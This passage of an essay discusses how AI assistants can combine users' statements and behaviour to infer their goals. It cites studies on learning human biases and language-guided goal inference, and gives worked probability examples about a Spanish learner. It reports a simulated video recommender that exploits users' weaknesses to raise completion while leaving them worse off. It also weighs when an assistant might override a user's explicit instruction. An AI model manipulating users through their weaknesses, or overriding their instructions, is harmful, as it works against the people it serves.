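People's statements can supply some of the missing assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) discusses a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer with the wrong theory of her biases might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again. An observer who already knows what she wants in some tasks can see how she goes wrong in those and allow for similar mistakes in others.

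Shah and colleagues tested this approach with simulated agents on a navigation task. Learning how an agent chose could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network they used to learn this planned imperfectly, and its errors outweighed the gains from the approach.

The learner's own reports could serve as the known goals. On some mornings she may tell the assistant that she wants to practice, and on others that she just needs her emails sent. The assistant can compare how often she accepts drafts on each kind of day. The comparison will understate the real difference because some of her statements will be wrong. If *r* is 0.5 and the two goals are equally common, true acceptance rates of 60% and 80% would appear as 65% and 75%. But an assistant with a reasonable estimate of *r* can correct for this.

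Speaking is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to reports too. A sufficiently perverse planner could make someone always say the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions. To use reports at all, an assistant must assume that people express their goals at least some of the time, which means that *r* is above zero. This is also a normative assumption, but a modest one, and ordinary conversation would be impossible without it.

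Safety is another reason to ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommended videos and knew both its users' preferences and their weaknesses. Users finished 77% of the videos it chose, compared with 46% for a system that picked the video each user would most prefer. But the first system left users worse off than not watching, with an average reward of −2.4, while the second gave them about +3. These figures follow from the rules of the simulation, under which users gained nothing from having their weaknesses exploited, but they illustrate how an assistant that learned what flatters or tempts the learner could use that knowledge against her.

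### Systems that combine words and actions

Some systems already use Bayes' rule to combine the two kinds of evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant for simulated tasks. In one set of puzzles, a person is trying to reach one of four colored gems behind locked doors, and may ask for "the red key" when there are three. The assistant considers every possible goal, works out what the person would probably do and say to reach it, and uses a language model to judge how well each plan fits the person's words. The table shows the average probability the assistant gave to the true goal.

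| Evidence | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Guessing among four gems would give the right one a probability of 0.25, so actions alone helped very little in the puzzles. Human observers who saw both the actions and the instruction gave it an average probability of 0.67. In a related study, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), instructions made inferring the true goal much faster, and actions resolved the remaining ambiguity.

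These results show that combining evidence is useful, but they don't measure how often people know their own goals. The researchers wrote the puzzles so that the instructions were often ambiguous, and their model assumes that the person knows which gem she wants. A developer could allow for imperfect self-knowledge by adding the mixture with *r* and *q* to the part of the model that handles words.

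Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also explain why an assistant should not treat its own actions as evidence of what the user wants. Otherwise, an assistant that has done nothing so far might conclude that the user's goal requires no help. Likewise, the learner's assistant can't infer whether she wanted full drafts from the fact that it offered her ten. It must rely on her responses, interpreted in light of what it showed her.

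Newer systems look for longer-term aims. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and Lam, 2026) describes a student who uses AI for an overdue computer science assignment. An assistant that looked only at this might help her finish the next one faster. From her other activity, their system infers that she loves learning but has too many commitments, so it can protect time for study in her calendar. The inference is plausible, but a student who only wants to pass the course could leave a similar record, so the system would do well to ask her.

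### What an assistant should do

Under this model, a good question can provide as much evidence as many observations. In the example used to estimate *r*, people's answers after seeing their record had an *r* of 0.8. If *q* is 0.5, such an answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The learner would have to make about 24 independent choices, with the same share of acceptances, to offset this evidence. The later answer adds less if it repeats part of what she said before.

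The assistant should ask the learner about specific kinds of help. "Do you want me to write the whole email, or give you the verbs and check your sentences?" leaves less room for her general self-image to shape the answer than "Do you want to learn?" The assistant can then show her the record in neutral terms: "You sent eight of the last ten drafts and wrote two emails yourself." *Trust by Design* (2026) describes a system for reflective conversation that gives descriptive rather than evaluative feedback, which users can check against their own responses. If the assistant told the learner she relied on it too much, she might defend herself instead of considering the question.

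The learner should also be able to correct the assistant's inferences about her goals. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends that AI systems suggest and revise possible goals while people shape and endorse the ones that guide the system. It cites a study that compared goals written by an AI with goals people had chosen for themselves. The AI's goals were just as relevant and better worded, but people acted on their own more often. So if she changes "improve professional Spanish" to "write to Marta without help," the assistant should keep her version.

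Asking too often would make the assistant tiresome. *Vision* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in assistants that act without being asked, suggests that these assistants remember which questions the user has answered and ask again only if there is evidence that her preference has changed. They could also act more freely in familiar, low-risk situations. The learner shouldn't have to explain her goal before every email, but if she went a month without choosing an outline, the assistant would have good reason to ask about her goal again.

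The assistant needs stronger evidence to override an explicit instruction than to override a guess about her goal. Suppose she has told it not to write full drafts. If it writes one and is wrong, it has disobeyed her and taken away the practice she wanted. If it obeys and she really wanted a draft, she loses a few minutes and can change the instruction. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the assistant should override her only when it is more than 90% sure that she wants finished text. In the worked example, the probability that she wanted finished text was 45% or 62%, depending on *r*.

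With *r* at 0.5, she would have to accept 80% of the drafts over about 36 independent choices to reach 90%. If her choices correlate at one third, she could never reach it by accepting drafts on the same screen, so the assistant would have to ask her or give her a different set of options. Even then, an instruction is partly a decision about what should happen, not only evidence of what she wants, so the assistant should normally raise its doubts with her before acting on them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that current models differ in how they resolve such conflicts.

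Sometimes the instruction is mistaken but the goal is clear. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a user who sees an error about a missing software package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. If he asks the agent to install the package, obeying him won't fix the error. The agent can explain what is wrong and switch to the right environment without assuming he wants anything other than a working program.

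### People who defend a false self-image

A critic might say that asking people about their goals repeatedly will only give them more chances to defend a false image of themselves. The learner may like being someone who is learning Spanish, and say each time that she is learning it, whatever she does. For a related reason, the observer that Biechy and colleagues describe does not use people's reports of their experience. A system that takes such reports at face value may become sycophantic and reinforce the bias it is supposed to detect.

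The mixture model already allows for a false self-image through *q*, and it discounts repeated statements as it does repeated clicks. If she would give the same answer from self-image every time, saying "I want to learn" twice still has a likelihood ratio of 3, not 9. Her statement could count *against* her wanting to learn only if people who don't want to learn were more likely to say it than those who do. The model rules this out when *r* is at least 0.5, even if everyone without the goal who speaks from self-image claims to have it.

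The assistant can also offer her the slower outline alongside the finished draft, so that acting on her self-image takes extra time. If she turns down every outline, even on quiet afternoons, the assistant should lower its probability that she wants to learn.

Some people will still insist on goals they don't have, and an assistant that respects their instructions will sometimes help them with the wrong thing. For the learner, that might mean a few slow emails. The harm could be much greater for a man who calls himself a cautious investor but keeps making reckless trades. The assistant should show him the losses plainly and ask whether he wants a limit on his trades, but it would still need his agreement to impose one.
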